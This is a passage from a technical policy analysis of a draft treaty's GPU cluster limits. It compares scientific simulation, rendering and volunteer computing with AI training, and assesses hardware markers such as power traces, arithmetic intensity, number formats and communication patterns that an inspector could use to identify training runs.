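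LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, runs far slower when solving sparse systems of equations, where most entries are zero, than dense ones, where few are. LUMI (2025) reports 379.7 petaflops (10^15 FLOP per second) on a benchmark that solves a dense system, but 4.587 petaflops, about 1.2 percent as much, on one that solves a sparse system by repeatedly improving an approximate solution. An engineering group could therefore own many H100-equivalents and get only a small fraction of their rated speed.

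Much engineering simulation still runs on CPUs. Sigma2's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the annual report of Norway's national computing provider, puts fluid dynamics at 13 percent of CPU use but does not list it among the five largest fields on GPUs. The largest CPU project, on hydrogen combustion, used 203 million CPU hours. In France, a study of airflow in compressors ran its detailed simulations, with 50 million elements each, on 640 CPU cores. Under the MIRI draft, these CPUs probably would not count, like the CPUs in Pixar's render farm.

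Engineers are moving some work to GPUs. SINTEF Energi, a Norwegian research institute, used Olivia, Norway's newest supercomputer, to test simulations that help hydropower operators plan production. Olivia opened with 304 Nvidia Grace Hopper GPUs, about 304 H100-equivalents. The chair of GENCI's committee on combustion and multiphase flows reports that lattice Boltzmann methods run well on GPUs. These methods simulate a fluid through exchanges between neighboring cells.

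Materials engineers have run simulations on some of the largest GPU machines. *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) describes simulations on Summit and Frontier, two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Precipitates are small particles that form inside an alloy and change its strength as it ages. A phase-field program tracks their growth on a grid. Each Summit server had six V100s, so a run would have exceeded MIRI's speed limit at 22 servers. Each Frontier server has four AMD MI250X GPUs with 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so a run would exceed the memory limit at three servers and the speed limit at 11.

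### Documented runs against the limit of 16

The table converts GPUs into H100-equivalents by their dense 16-bit rates, in trillions of operations per second: 125 for the V100, 312 for the A100, 383 for the MI250X and 990 for the GPU in a GH200. The molecular dynamics runs come from Welch and colleagues and the climate runs from Klocke and colleagues, who also collected results from other models. They give the size of the LUMI run as about 95 percent of the machine, which has 11,900 GPUs according to ITPro's *Inside Lumi, one of the world’s greenest supercomputers*.

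| Run | GPU type | Count | H100-equivalents | Over 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics, 21,000 to 3 million atoms | V100 | 1 | 0.13 | no |
| The same simulations on newer hardware | GH200 | 1 | 1 | no |
| ICON climate model, 10 km, smallest run | GH200 | 32 | 32 | yes |
| ICON, 10 km, largest run | GH200 | 512 | 512 | yes |
| ICON, 1.25 km, smallest run | GH200 | 2,048 | 2,048 | yes |
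| ICON, 1.25 km, without the carbon cycle, on LUMI | MI250X | about 11,300 | about 4,400 | yes |
| ICON, 1.25 km, on Alps in Switzerland | GH200 | 8,192 | 8,192 | yes |
| SCREAM atmosphere model, 3.25 km, on Frontier | MI250X | 32,768 | about 12,700 | yes |
| ICON, 1.25 km, on JUPITER | GH200 | 20,480 | 20,480 | yes |

Published GPU counts are not always comparable because an MI250X contains two separate processor dies. *Democratizing AI* (2025), which reports training language models on Frontier and Alps, counts the pair as one GPU, as the table does. The phase-field study counts each die as a GPU, which doubles the count for the same hardware.

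The table applies the limit to single runs, but the draft applies it to the whole cluster. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 GPU jobs run in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. About 85 percent used one server with four A100s, or 1.3 H100-equivalents. Perlmutter assigns whole servers, so some of those jobs got more than they needed, and in 12 percent of the four-GPU jobs three of the GPUs were idle. The whole cluster has 7,168 A100s, about 2,260 H100-equivalents, so registration and monitoring would apply to all these users, however small their jobs.

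### How much public GPU time goes to other work

GENCI's report gives the clearest published split. AI accounted for 76 percent of the GPU hours used on France's national machines, and everything else for 24 percent. "AI" here includes scientific projects that may also run conventional simulations. One contributor notes that in 2025 GENCI for the first time allocated more hours to "AI for Science" than to traditional AI research. Some projects outside the AI category also train or run neural networks, so the true share of non-AI work could be higher or lower than 24 percent.

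Other centers publish less precise figures. LUMI says over half of its computing resources have gone to AI-related research and innovation since it opened, but it does not separate GPUs from CPUs. Non-AI work therefore took less than half of the total, and probably a smaller share of GPU time, since AI work depends more heavily on GPUs.

Norway's figures are harder to interpret because Sigma2 reports use by scientific field. Geosciences took 44.5 percent of GPU use in 2025, followed by informatics with 16 percent, biosciences with 12, chemistry with 8 and physics with 4.5. Much of the geoscience share may have been AI rather than climate and ocean models. One company, DigiFarm, which trains AI models to analyze satellite images of farmland, accounted for 26 percent of all GPU use. If Sigma2 assigned the company to a single field, only geosciences was large enough to include it, and more than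 half of geoscience GPU time would have gone to AI.

Perlmutter seems to do more simulation. Cankur and colleagues found that 44 percent of its GPU jobs used only 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks rarely need. Only 6 percent used tensor cores alone. These shares of jobs don't show how Perlmutter's GPU hours divide between simulation and AI, because a few large jobs can use more GPU time than thousands of small ones.

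Some simulation projects are very large. The US program INCITE awards time on the Department of Energy's biggest supercomputers. For 2026, it gave a project on the structure of atomic nuclei one million server-hours on Frontier, equal to about 177 H100s running all year (INCITE, 2026). The project also received time on two other machines. OLCF (2026), the center that operates Frontier, lists another 470,000 server-hours for an astrophysics project, equal to about 83 H100s running all year.

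### Volunteer computing

Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that studies how proteins move, uses home computers to run ensembles, which are sets of many simulations of the same protein. Its servers divide each simulation into short consecutive pieces called work units. A volunteer's computer downloads a unit containing the atoms' positions and velocities, computes the next stretch of motion, and sends back the result. The server uses that result to make the next unit, which it sends to whichever suitable computer requests work. Units from one simulation have to run in order, but different simulations can run at the same time in thousands of homes.

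Folding@home work units, like most molecular dynamics simulations, are small enough to run on a single GPU. *Research*, a page on an unofficial Folding@home site, describes a project from Washington University in St. Louis on myosins, the proteins that power muscle contraction. Each unit in that project contains 196,647 atoms, well within one GPU's capacity.

BOINC is software that many separate projects use to run computations on volunteers' machines. GPUGRID uses it for molecular simulations, and NumberFields at Arizona State University uses it for a problem in pure mathematics. Volunteers choose which projects to support and can switch between them.

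Folding@home grew very large in spring 2020, when the public joined its COVID-19 research. AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* reported nearly 430,000 GPUs and 4.63 million CPU cores, with a combined speed above 1.5 exaflops (1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second). This was ten times the benchmark speed of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The count included any processor that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so the processors were never all online at once. Dividing 1.5 exaflops by an H100's 16-bit rate gives about 1,500 H100-equivalents, but the comparison is rough because Folding@home's figure did not measure 16-bit speed.

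There is less evidence on the current size of these networks. In January 2026, a hobbyist team tracked its results in a forum thread, *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026). The team had about 40 active members and ranked sixth or seventh among all Folding@home teams in daily output. Such a high rank for so few people probably means that a small number of dedicated owners did much of the network's work, but it doesn't show the network's total size.

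BOINC publishes a running total in petaflops, which its website code estimates by dividing the credit that projects awarded in a day by 200 million. Credit is points for completed work, so it can differ greatly from what the hardware could do. GPUGRID's *Top computers* lists one machine with two GeForce RTX 4070 cards and an average daily credit of about 209,000. Under BOINC's formula, this equals roughly one trillion operations per second, while the two cards have a combined peak of about 58 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. The machine may have run for only part of the day, but a regulator who used credit to estimate capacity could be wrong by a factor of fifty or more.

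Credit is a poor guide to AI capacity. The machines ranked 59th and 60th in Arizona State University's *Top computers* (2026) earned nearly the same average credit on NumberFields, but one has an RTX 5070, the most common card in the November 2026 Steam survey, and the other has a GTX 1660 Ti from 2019, which has no tensor cores.

It is unclear whether MIRI's definition of a covered cluster includes these networks. Volunteers' cards are neither in one place nor joined by fast enough links, so they would count together only if someone has networked them "to perform workloads together". Folding@home would meet that condition on a broad reading, because its servers direct all the cards toward one research program, but not on a narrow one, because each card finishes its own work unit without exchanging data with the others.

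If the broad reading applied, it is hard to see who could register the cluster. The university running the servers doesn't own or control the cards. Each volunteer controls only one or two cards and doesn't know where the others are, and some volunteers appear in the public lists only as "Anonymous". The draft's requirements for 90-day reports and 14 days' notice before moving a chip would also be hard to apply, because volunteers can join one day and leave the next.

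Cards also move between projects. The hobbyist team's output fell for a few days in January 2026, and the member keeping the tally hoped it would recover after a challenge ended at PrimeGrid, a BOINC project that searches for prime numbers. A regulator who counted every card that worked for each project over 50 days could count the same card twice. If the regulator counted only the cards online at a given moment, the cluster would change every hour.

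Exempting all home computers connected over the internet would solve this problem, but it would also reopen a loophole that MIRI tried to narrow in April 2026, which is to spread training over thousands of small sites. A narrower exemption could cover networks whose computers contact a central server only to collect a unit of work and return the result. Distributed training can also work this way, with each site training for a while and then sending its changes to the model to a central server, so the exemption would need to limit how often the computers report and how much data they send.

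## How the computation of training differs from rendering and simulation

Training, rendering and simulation can each keep a GPU busy for weeks, so an inspector learns little from heavy use alone. But the programs use the chip differently. Some of the differences follow from the mathematics of training, and removing them would slow or stop the training run. Others reflect how programmers write software today, and a new version of a library could erase them.

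### The physical trace of a training step

In the forward pass, a network layer multiplies a matrix X, which holds a batch of B inputs, by its k-by-n parameter matrix W. This takes 2Bkn operations. The backward pass starts from a matrix G, which holds the effect of each of the layer's outputs on the error. It multiplies Xᵀ (X with its rows and columns swapped) by G to get the gradient, which the update later uses to adjust the parameters. It also multiplies G by Wᵀ to pass the error down to the layer below. Each of these products takes another 2Bkn operations, so the backward pass needs about twice as many as the forward pass.

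With B = 8,192 and k = n = 4,096, an H100 at its full 16-bit rate would need about 0.28 milliseconds for the forward pass and 0.56 for the backward pass. The update has one operation for every 25,000 in the two passes. It would still take about 0.06 milliseconds with 32-bit parameters, because the chip has to read every parameter and its gradient from memory and write the new value back. The chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle during that time.

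Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the effect on a single Nvidia H200. They clamped a coil around the GPU's power cables and took ten million readings per second while the chip trained and ran seventeen language models. The weight update appeared as a brief, deep dip in power. Inference lacks this dip because it has no backward pass and no update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of parameters, which shortens the dip. Gradient accumulation makes dips less frequent by combining the gradients of several batches before each update.

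The backward pass is harder to see in a power reading because it consists of the same kind of matrix products as the forward pass, so it mostly draws similar power for longer. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a piece of text takes about three times the energy of running inference on it, and they regard this as a constraint that evaders can't escape. But a power meter doesn't show how much text the chip has processed.

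Training also takes more memory than inference. A common method keeps 16 bytes per parameter for the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes for these values, compared with 14 gigabytes for inference in 16 bits. The program also stores each layer's inputs until the backward pass has used them. This storage fills and empties at every step, but AI software usually reserves the memory once and keeps it, so measured memory use rises early and then stays level. A climate model that sets up its grid at the start and keeps it until the end could produce much the same reading.

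When several chips train one network, they must also combine their results. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has a full copy of the network and works on its own data, and the chips average their gradients before the update. For larger networks, each chip stores only part of the parameters. The chips collect the missing parts before they compute a layer (an all-gather), then add up the gradients and divide the result among themselves (a reduce-scatter). Rahman and Tajdari report that their workload classifier learned to recognize this traffic in training runs with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

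### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. The roofline model uses it to calculate the highest speed a program can reach. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?*, give it in this form:

speed = min(P, M × I)

Here P is the chip's peak rate in FLOP/s, M is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the intensity. A program is memory-bound if M × I is the smaller term and compute-bound if P is. The two terms are equal when I = P/M, the chip's balance point.

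An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s. Jayswal's *Roofline Analysis* uses a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for it, which puts the balance point at about 295 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 10 could reach only 33.5 trillion FLOP/s, about 3 percent of the peak. For 64-bit arithmetic on the ordinary cores, the peak is 34 trillion FLOP/s and the balance point is about 10.

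| Computation | Number format | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times a vector | 64-bit | 0.17 |
| Simple parameter update | 32-bit | 0.17 |
| Grid update from 5 points | 64-bit | 0.63 |
| Ray tracing, box tests | 32-bit | about 1 |
| Fourier transform of a 1,024³ grid | 64-bit | about 1.6 |
| Network layers during inference on batches | 16-bit | 147 to 1,766 |
| Product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices | 16-bit | 341 |

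A sparse solver spends most of its time multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. For each nonzero entry, the chip fetches an 8-byte value and a 4-byte column number and does two operations, or two operations per 12 bytes. A five-point grid update does ten operations per point and at best moves 16 bytes, reading and writing each point once. The figures for the sparse matrix and the grid come from Zhang and colleagues.

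The value for the Fourier transform combines its memory traffic and its operation count. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, calculates that memory bandwidth alone would make a 1,024³ transform take at least 12.9 milliseconds on Nvidia's B300, which moves 8 terabytes per second. That implies about 103 gigabytes of traffic. The standard operation count for a transform of N points is 5N log₂N, which is about 161 billion here.

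The arithmetic intensity of ray tracing is harder to estimate. Chips and Cheese's *Raytracing on Intel’s Arc B580* (2025) reports that each ray in a path-traced scene took an average of 39.5 steps through nested boxes. Each step reads a 64-byte record, and a record that stores boxes describes six. Testing a ray against a box takes about twelve operations plus some comparisons, so the intensity is roughly 1 operation per byte. At the measured 468 million rays per second, reading the records would take 1.2 terabytes per second, more than twice the card's memory bandwidth. Caches must therefore have supplied most of the records, and the intensity relative to main memory was higher. Dedicated ray tracing units do the tests, and their makers disclose little about them. *Ray-by-Ray* (2026) describes an attempt to work out the design of Nvidia's units by timing individual calls.

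Matrix multiplication has a much higher intensity because it uses each number many times. Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the operations by eight but the data by only four, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) gives an intensity of 341 for matrices of size 1,024. The same formula gives 1,365 for matrices of size 4,096.

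Measurements on real simulation software are consistent with this. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, tested 47 configurations of eleven scientific programs and benchmarks on an AMD data center GPU. Most were memory-bound, and ten of the eleven programs spent little of their time on large matrix products.

### Arithmetic intensity as a marker

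A monitor could use the gap of a hundredfold or more between a grid update and a large matrix product to distinguish most simulation from most training. This gap does not distinguish training from other work that multiplies large matrices.

Rahman and Tajdari chose 286 non-training configurations as difficult cases, ran them on an H100, and compared their intensity with that of training runs. The intensity of 101 of them, or 35.3 percent, fell within the range for training. All 286 involved neural networks: image recognition, language models reading a prompt or writing a reply, networks in shorter number formats, and a training program with its backward pass and update removed. None was a simulation or a renderer, so the 35.3 percent doesn't measure how often a monitor would mistake those for training. It isn't an estimate for ordinary inference either, because they chose difficult cases.

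Software can also change a network's intensity without changing its results. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a way to merge two operations so that intermediate results never go to main memory, which raised intensity in one small model from 319 to 1,107 FLOP per byte. Training can also have low intensity. *Fully-fused Multi-Layer Perceptrons on Intel Data Center GPUs* (2024) calculates that inference on small networks is limited to 32 FLOP per byte when the layers run one at a time. Merging the layers raises intensity by up to sixteen times for inference but at most doubles it for training.

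Some non-AI programs are at the high end too. Some quantum chemistry methods consist largely of matrix products, and *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) analyzes those in one such method, coupled cluster. Radio astronomers combine the signals of many antennas by multiplying matrices. *The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (2025) presents a library for this work that is compute-bound on large matrices and reaches 50 to 85 percent of the tensor cores' peak. The library resembles a neural network in its intensity, its 16-bit numbers and its use of tensor cores.

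An inspector also can't assume that a simulation will leave the arithmetic units idle. Moving a program to another chip changes the balance point but not the program's intensity. Świrydowicz and colleagues put the 64-bit balance point at 1.5 FLOP per byte on Nvidia's new Rubin and 0.21 on AMD's MI455X. These values are low because both chips have fast memory and little 64-bit capacity. Of the 131 computations measured in the eleven programs, about 50 would become compute-bound on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

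### Number format and the emulation of 64-bit arithmetic

A program that does most of its arithmetic in 64 bits is very unlikely to be training a large network, since 64-bit arithmetic would make training many times slower with no benefit. KempnerPulse, a monitoring program from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, relies on this. According to the institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the program labels a GPU as doing scientific work if its 64-bit units are active at least 20 percent of the time and its cores at least 50 percent.

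The marker doesn't help with programs that use shorter formats. Games, film renderers and most molecular dynamics programs work mainly in 32 bits, which AI developers can also use. AI formats also keep getting shorter, so a monitor that looked for 16-bit arithmetic would need repeated revision. Matsuoka cites a 4-bit training run that matched an 8-bit one.

Chip makers are also removing the hardware that makes 64-bit work easy to recognize. According to Matsuoka, Nvidia's B200 performs about 40 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, and its successor, the B300, performs about 1.3 trillion. The rate returns to 33 trillion on Rubin and is 5 trillion on the MI455X. To compensate, Nvidia uses emulation, where tensor cores multiply 64-bit matrices by computing many products in a format with fewer bits. Nvidia's standard matrix library has included this since October 2025.

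The usual method is the Ozaki scheme. Its original version splits each matrix into slices that each hold a few digits of every entry, multiplies every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other, and adds the results. Full accuracy with 8-bit integers takes seven or eight slices per matrix, so up to 64 products.

The newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders and needs fewer products. Take 47 × 36. Dividing 47 by 11, 13 and 15 leaves remainders of 3, 8 and 2, and dividing 36 leaves 3, 10 and 6. Multiplying the pairs gives 9, 80 and 12, which leave remainders of 9, 2 and 12 on division by the same three numbers. Only one number from 0 to 2,144 has those remainders, and it is 1,692, the correct product. For matrices, the program does the following:

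1. It multiplies the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other by powers of two and rounds the entries to integers.
2. It computes the remainders of all entries for 15 or 16 divisors, each small enough for the remainders to fit in 8 bits. No two divisors share a common factor.
3. Tensor cores multiply the matrices of remainders, with one product for each divisor.
4. The program reconstructs each entry of the result from its remainders and reverses the scaling.

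With 8-bit floating-point numbers, the program needs about 12 divisors but must compute three products for each. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the method to 4-bit tensor cores.

Świrydowicz and colleagues measured the speed and memory use of emulation. For matrices of size 16,384, a B200 reached 131 trillion FLOP/s with emulation and 36 trillion without. A GB300, which contains the B300 generation of GPU, reached 64 trillion with emulation and 1.1 trillion without. Emulation sped up calculations on small matrices much less, and sometimes slowed them down. At size 1,024, emulation with 16 divisors ran at less than a third of the B200's normal speed. Emulation also needs much more memory. Multiplying two matrices of size 40,960 took about 120 gigabytes instead of 37.5.

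The results were accurate in most tests but not in one. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gave the same answer as before. Emulation lost accuracy as the range of powers grew, and its results were plainly wrong once the powers ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴. A simulation whose values differ that much in size would need extra checks.

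Researchers disagree about how many simulations will use emulation. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, argues that 8-bit tensor cores could do the bulk of the matrix work in most major types of scientific computation. He relies mainly on a performance model, and he concedes that multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector still runs better on ordinary 64-bit units and that an emulated Fourier transform takes about five to seven times as long as the minimum set by memory bandwidth. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing. They work for AMD, which plans to sell a chip with strong 64-bit hardware, but their measurements fit the low intensities in the table. The lower estimate seems more plausible for existing programs.

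Even at 10 percent, number format becomes a weaker marker. KempnerPulse checks for tensor core activity before it checks for 64-bit arithmetic. If the tensor cores are active at least half the time and the cores at least 60 percent, it applies a label defined as AI training or large-scale inference. A chemistry program that ran mostly on emulation would get this label even though its results are 64-bit. Because of emulation, a limit on number formats, one of the enforcement tools in MIRI's draft treaty, would also slow some 64-bit programs. If a regulator disabled short formats on a GB300, a program that multiplies large 64-bit matrices would drop from 64 trillion FLOP/s to 1.1 trillion.

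### Tensor core activity

Tensor core activity shows little more than that a program is multiplying matrices. Inference, antenna signal processing and emulated chemistry all use tensor cores. The activity doesn't show the number format either, because the tensor cores of the A100 and H100 can also do 64-bit arithmetic.

Grid simulations may also use tensor cores. *Do We Need Tensor Cores for Stencil Computations?* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that rearrange a grid update into a matrix product. These programs merge several time steps into one to make the product large enough. On a flat grid where each point depends on the nine points in a square around it, three separate steps take 27 multiply-and-add operations per point, while one merged step takes 49. The merged step can still be faster because the chip reads and writes the grid once instead of three times. Gu and colleagues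 report that three such programs ran 1.48, 2.23 and 4.60 times as fast as one that used ordinary cores.

Zhang and colleagues are skeptical of such gains. They show that doubling the arithmetic rate, as 64-bit tensor cores do, can speed up a memory-bound program by at most a third, even if the chip never overlaps arithmetic with memory access. When they compared grid programs that merged the same number of steps, the versions for ordinary cores were usually faster. The reported gains can still be real, since much of the speedup may come from merging steps, which ordinary cores can also do. Climate and flow programs therefore have little reason to move to tensor cores today, though a few may do so.

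The absence of tensor core activity is more informative. An H100's ordinary cores do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit tensor rate, so training a large network without tensor cores would take about fifteen times as many chips or fifteen times as long.

### Rhythm and communication

Training and simulation both repeat the same step thousands of times, so regular repetition alone doesn't distinguish training from molecular dynamics. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the power signal of AI work varies mostly at frequencies below about 20 kilohertz. The fastest simulations in GROMACS, a molecular dynamics program, complete 5,000 to 10,000 time steps per second, which is within that range.

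Training also alternates between heavy arithmetic and an update that needs little arithmetic, and this pattern is more distinctive. Grid simulations and sparse solvers are memory-bound nearly throughout, so their phases differ less. The closest match is probably a program that solves a large dense system of equations. It alternates between processing a narrow block of columns, which offers little parallel work, and computing a large matrix product to update the rest of the matrix. The standard benchmark for supercomputers works this way.

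Communication differs mainly in which chips exchange data and how much they send:

- In training, every chip contributes to a shared result whose size depends on the number of parameters. With 70 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is 140 gigabytes per update.
- In grid simulations and molecular dynamics, chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, and in a render farm they exchange almost nothing.
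- In a sparse solver, all chips also add up a few numbers at each round. This is the same kind of operation as averaging gradients, but with a tiny amount of data.
- In a large Fourier transform, every chip sends different data to every other chip. Some language models do this too, when they divide their layers into specialized parts on separate chips.

The timing of training traffic is easier to change than its content. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* notes that chips can send data while they compute, so the traffic doesn't have to interrupt computation. Distributed training can also space the exchanges far apart in time. A network that fits on one GPU can train without traffic between chips.

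### Physical limits and software habits

Three of these features have a basis in mathematics or hardware. Training by the standard method requires a backward pass with about twice the operations of the forward pass. It also has to write new values for the parameters it trains, which takes memory traffic but little arithmetic. If many chips train one network, they have to exchange their results at some point. The choice of number format, the interval between updates, the timing of messages and the rare use of tensor cores in simulation are conventions of current software.

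Training at scale requires high arithmetic intensity in practice, because limited memory bandwidth would otherwise leave most of the chip's computing capacity idle. An inspector could therefore clear a program by its low intensity, without identifying it. If trustworthy counters showed an average of 0.17 FLOP per byte on 16 H100s, the intensity of a sparse solver, the cluster could do at most 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, whatever it was running. It would take 35 years to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, compared with 7.3 days at the speed MIRI assumes.

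The argument is weaker for larger machines. JUPITER's 20,480 chips, at 4 terabytes per second each, could perform 10²² FLOP in about eight and a half days at the same intensity, although 10²⁴ would still take more than two years. The argument also doesn't apply to chemists or radio astronomers whose programs multiply large matrices. An inspector would have to distinguish their work from training by its timing and communication patterns, or check what the operator has declared.

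## Graphics and simulation programs that contain neural networks

Many graphics and simulation programs now contain neural networks, so a single program can do both AI and non-AI work. A game may use an already trained network to produce most of its pixels, and at least one game trains a network as it runs. A chemistry program may pause a simulation to refit the model that predicts forces between atoms. Whether a restriction affects these programs depends on how it defines the restricted activity.

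### Programs that only run a finished network

Games use neural networks mainly to avoid drawing every pixel themselves. In upscaling, the game draws a frame at low resolution and a network enlarges it. In frame generation, a network produces extra frames between those the game draws. Nvidia says that DLSS 4.5, its current set of these tools, can produce 23 out of every 24 pixels. A game would reach that ratio by drawing one frame in six at a quarter of the final pixel count.

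DLSS 5 appeared in September 2026 in the basketball game NBA 2K27. It adds a network that alters lighting and materials in the finished frame, such as how light passes through skin. It runs on a single card and works on any in the RTX 50 series, including the popular RTX 5070. AMD offers its own frame generation and a denoiser for ray-traced games.

A denoiser estimates a clean image from a grainy one, so the renderer can trace far fewer paths per pixel. Film renderers use denoisers, and video editing programs use neural networks to cut a person out of a background or enlarge old footage.

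In all these cases the maker trained the network beforehand, and the user's computer never changes its parameters. A limit on training could still delay new versions, such as the updated DLSS 5 models Nvidia has promised, if the training runs were large enough to fall under it.

### Programs that train a network while they work

Path tracing spends much of its time on light that has bounced several times. Müller, Rousselle and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Neural Radiance Caching for Path Tracing*, replaced the later bounces with the estimates of a small network, which the renderer trains as it draws. For each frame, the renderer does the following:

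1. It traces a short path through each pixel and stops once small errors in the network's estimate would blur out. The network estimates the light from the rest of the path.
2. It follows fewer than 3 percent of the paths for a few more bounces and records the light along them.
3. It divides 65,536 of these records into four batches and updates the network's parameters once per batch.
4. It averages the new parameters with earlier ones to reduce flicker.

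The network starts untrained and becomes usable after about eight frames, or 70 milliseconds. Training took about 1.1 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 3090.

Training the network takes very little compute. The network has at most about 25,000 parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each record, so one frame needs roughly 10 billion FLOP. At 60 frames per second, one player would have to play continuously for more than 500 years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. A million players would together reach it in under five hours, so a limit on training size makes sense here only if it counts each player's network separately.

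Players can already use this technique. In March 2025, Nvidia's *Half-Life 2 RTX Playable Demo Out Now* announced a free demo with a radiance cache that trains on the player's live game data and makes the game up to 15 percent faster. AMD has a similar cache in technical preview, but according to Wccftech's *FSR Radiance Caching Requires Further Development and Optimization*, there is no current plan to release it in the game Darktide, where AMD had demonstrated it. *Neural Caching of Prefiltered Radiance for Specular Lighting* (2026) extends the method to glossy reflections.

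Film studios may soon train networks for individual scenes. *Neural Render Proxies for Interactive and Differentiable Lighting* (Sancho, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Disney's research laboratory for artists who place the lights in a finished scene. These artists normally wait minutes to hours per frame to see the effect of each change. The tool runs the renderer once to record how light could travel through the scene, wherever the lights are placed, and trains a network on those records. Training takes between tens of minutes and a few hours, so it can run overnight. The artist can then move the lights and see the result at 30 to 60 frames per second. Even an H100 running at its full 16-bit rate for five hours would do 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the approval threshold.

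Chemists train models during a simulation for a different reason. The standard force formulas are fast but describe many materials poorly. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation, is more accurate but far too slow to run at every time step. A machine-learned force field is a model fitted to DFT results that predicts forces with a fraction of the computation. In on-the-fly fitting, the program simulates with its current force field and estimates the uncertainty of the predicted forces. When the uncertainty is too high, it runs a new DFT calculation, and it refits the force field once it has enough new results.

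This avoids most of the quantum calculations. *Origins of Pressure-Enhanced Thermal Transport in Organic Semiconductors* (2026) reports three simulations of 5,000 steps each, at increasing pressure, which added 222, 163 and 168 DFT results to the training data, or about one for every 27 steps. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, describes a simulation of molten lithium that covered half a microsecond with only about 50 additional DFT calculations.

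Some of these force fields are not neural networks. The review also covers FLARE, which uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts forces from an arrangement's similarity to stored examples. The organic semiconductor study used the force field built into VASP, a DFT program, which uses a related kind of regression. Both methods find their main coefficients by solving linear equations instead of taking many small gradient steps.

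*Full-data accuracy with fewer labels for training and fine-tuning machine-learning force fields* (2026) does use gradient steps. Its workflow for a battery electrolyte simulates 10 picoseconds of motion, saves 100 snapshots, picks ten unfamiliar ones, obtains reference forces for them and fine-tunes the model before the next round. An inspector who saw only simulation alternating with fitting would have trouble telling this workflow from the other two.

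### Gradient fitting without a conventional network

Gaussian splatting turns photographs of a place into a three-dimensional scene made of fuzzy colored blobs called Gaussians. In the common version, each Gaussian has 59 adjustable numbers for its position, size, orientation, opacity and color from different directions. The program draws the scene from the position of a real camera, compares the result with that camera's photograph, works backward to find how each number contributed to the error, and adjusts all the numbers. It repeats this thousands of times.

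A scene with 3 million Gaussians has 177 million adjustable numbers, as many as a small language model. The program runs a backward pass and updates parameters, as in a training run, but it spends its time sorting and blending Gaussians rather than multiplying large matrices. Some versions add a neural network. *Rotated Lights for Consistent and Efficient 2D Gaussians Inverse Rendering* (2026), for example, fits flat Gaussians to photographs and uses small networks to store the indirect light.

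Differentiable simulation applies the same procedure to physics. Let s be the state of the simulation, such as the temperatures in all cells, and θ the numbers to fit, such as a material's stiffness or the shape of a wing. Each time step computes sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, θ). After the last step, the program computes an error L, such as the difference from an experimental result. It then works backward through the time steps, using the chain rule to find ∂L/∂θ, and adjusts θ just as training adjusts a network's parameters, with time steps in place of layers.

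Weather centers have used a form of this for decades. In a method called 4D-Var, they run a weather model over the past several hours, compare it with observations, run a companion program backward to get the gradient, and adjust the starting state until the model and observations agree. The forecast starts from the adjusted state. The method uses no neural network and has mostly run on CPUs.

The Disney tool combines several of these activities. In one night and the following morning, it traces rays, trains a network, runs it, and fits lamp settings while the network stays fixed. Sancho and colleagues point out that film renderers usually can't calculate gradients. A network can, so an artist can paint the desired light onto an image, and the tool adjusts the lamps by gradient descent through the trained network.

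### Networks that replace the simulation

A learned weather model replaces the cell-by-cell physics with a neural network. Developers train it on decades of reconstructed past weather, typically to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports forecasts that beat both the European weather center's operational system and GenCast, an earlier learned model. A center that switches to such a model still makes weather forecasts, but its main computation becomes AI.

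Engineers similarly train networks, called surrogates, to estimate the results of simulations. For example, they might simulate the airflow around many car bodies and train a network on the results so that it can estimate the airflow around a new one almost instantly. One H100 training a surrogate for a week could do at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

Weather models are large enough to need a proper estimate. The training compute C is

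C = n × P × t × u

where n is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak rate in FLOP/s, t is the training time in seconds, and u is the utilization, the fraction of the peak that the program actually achieves.

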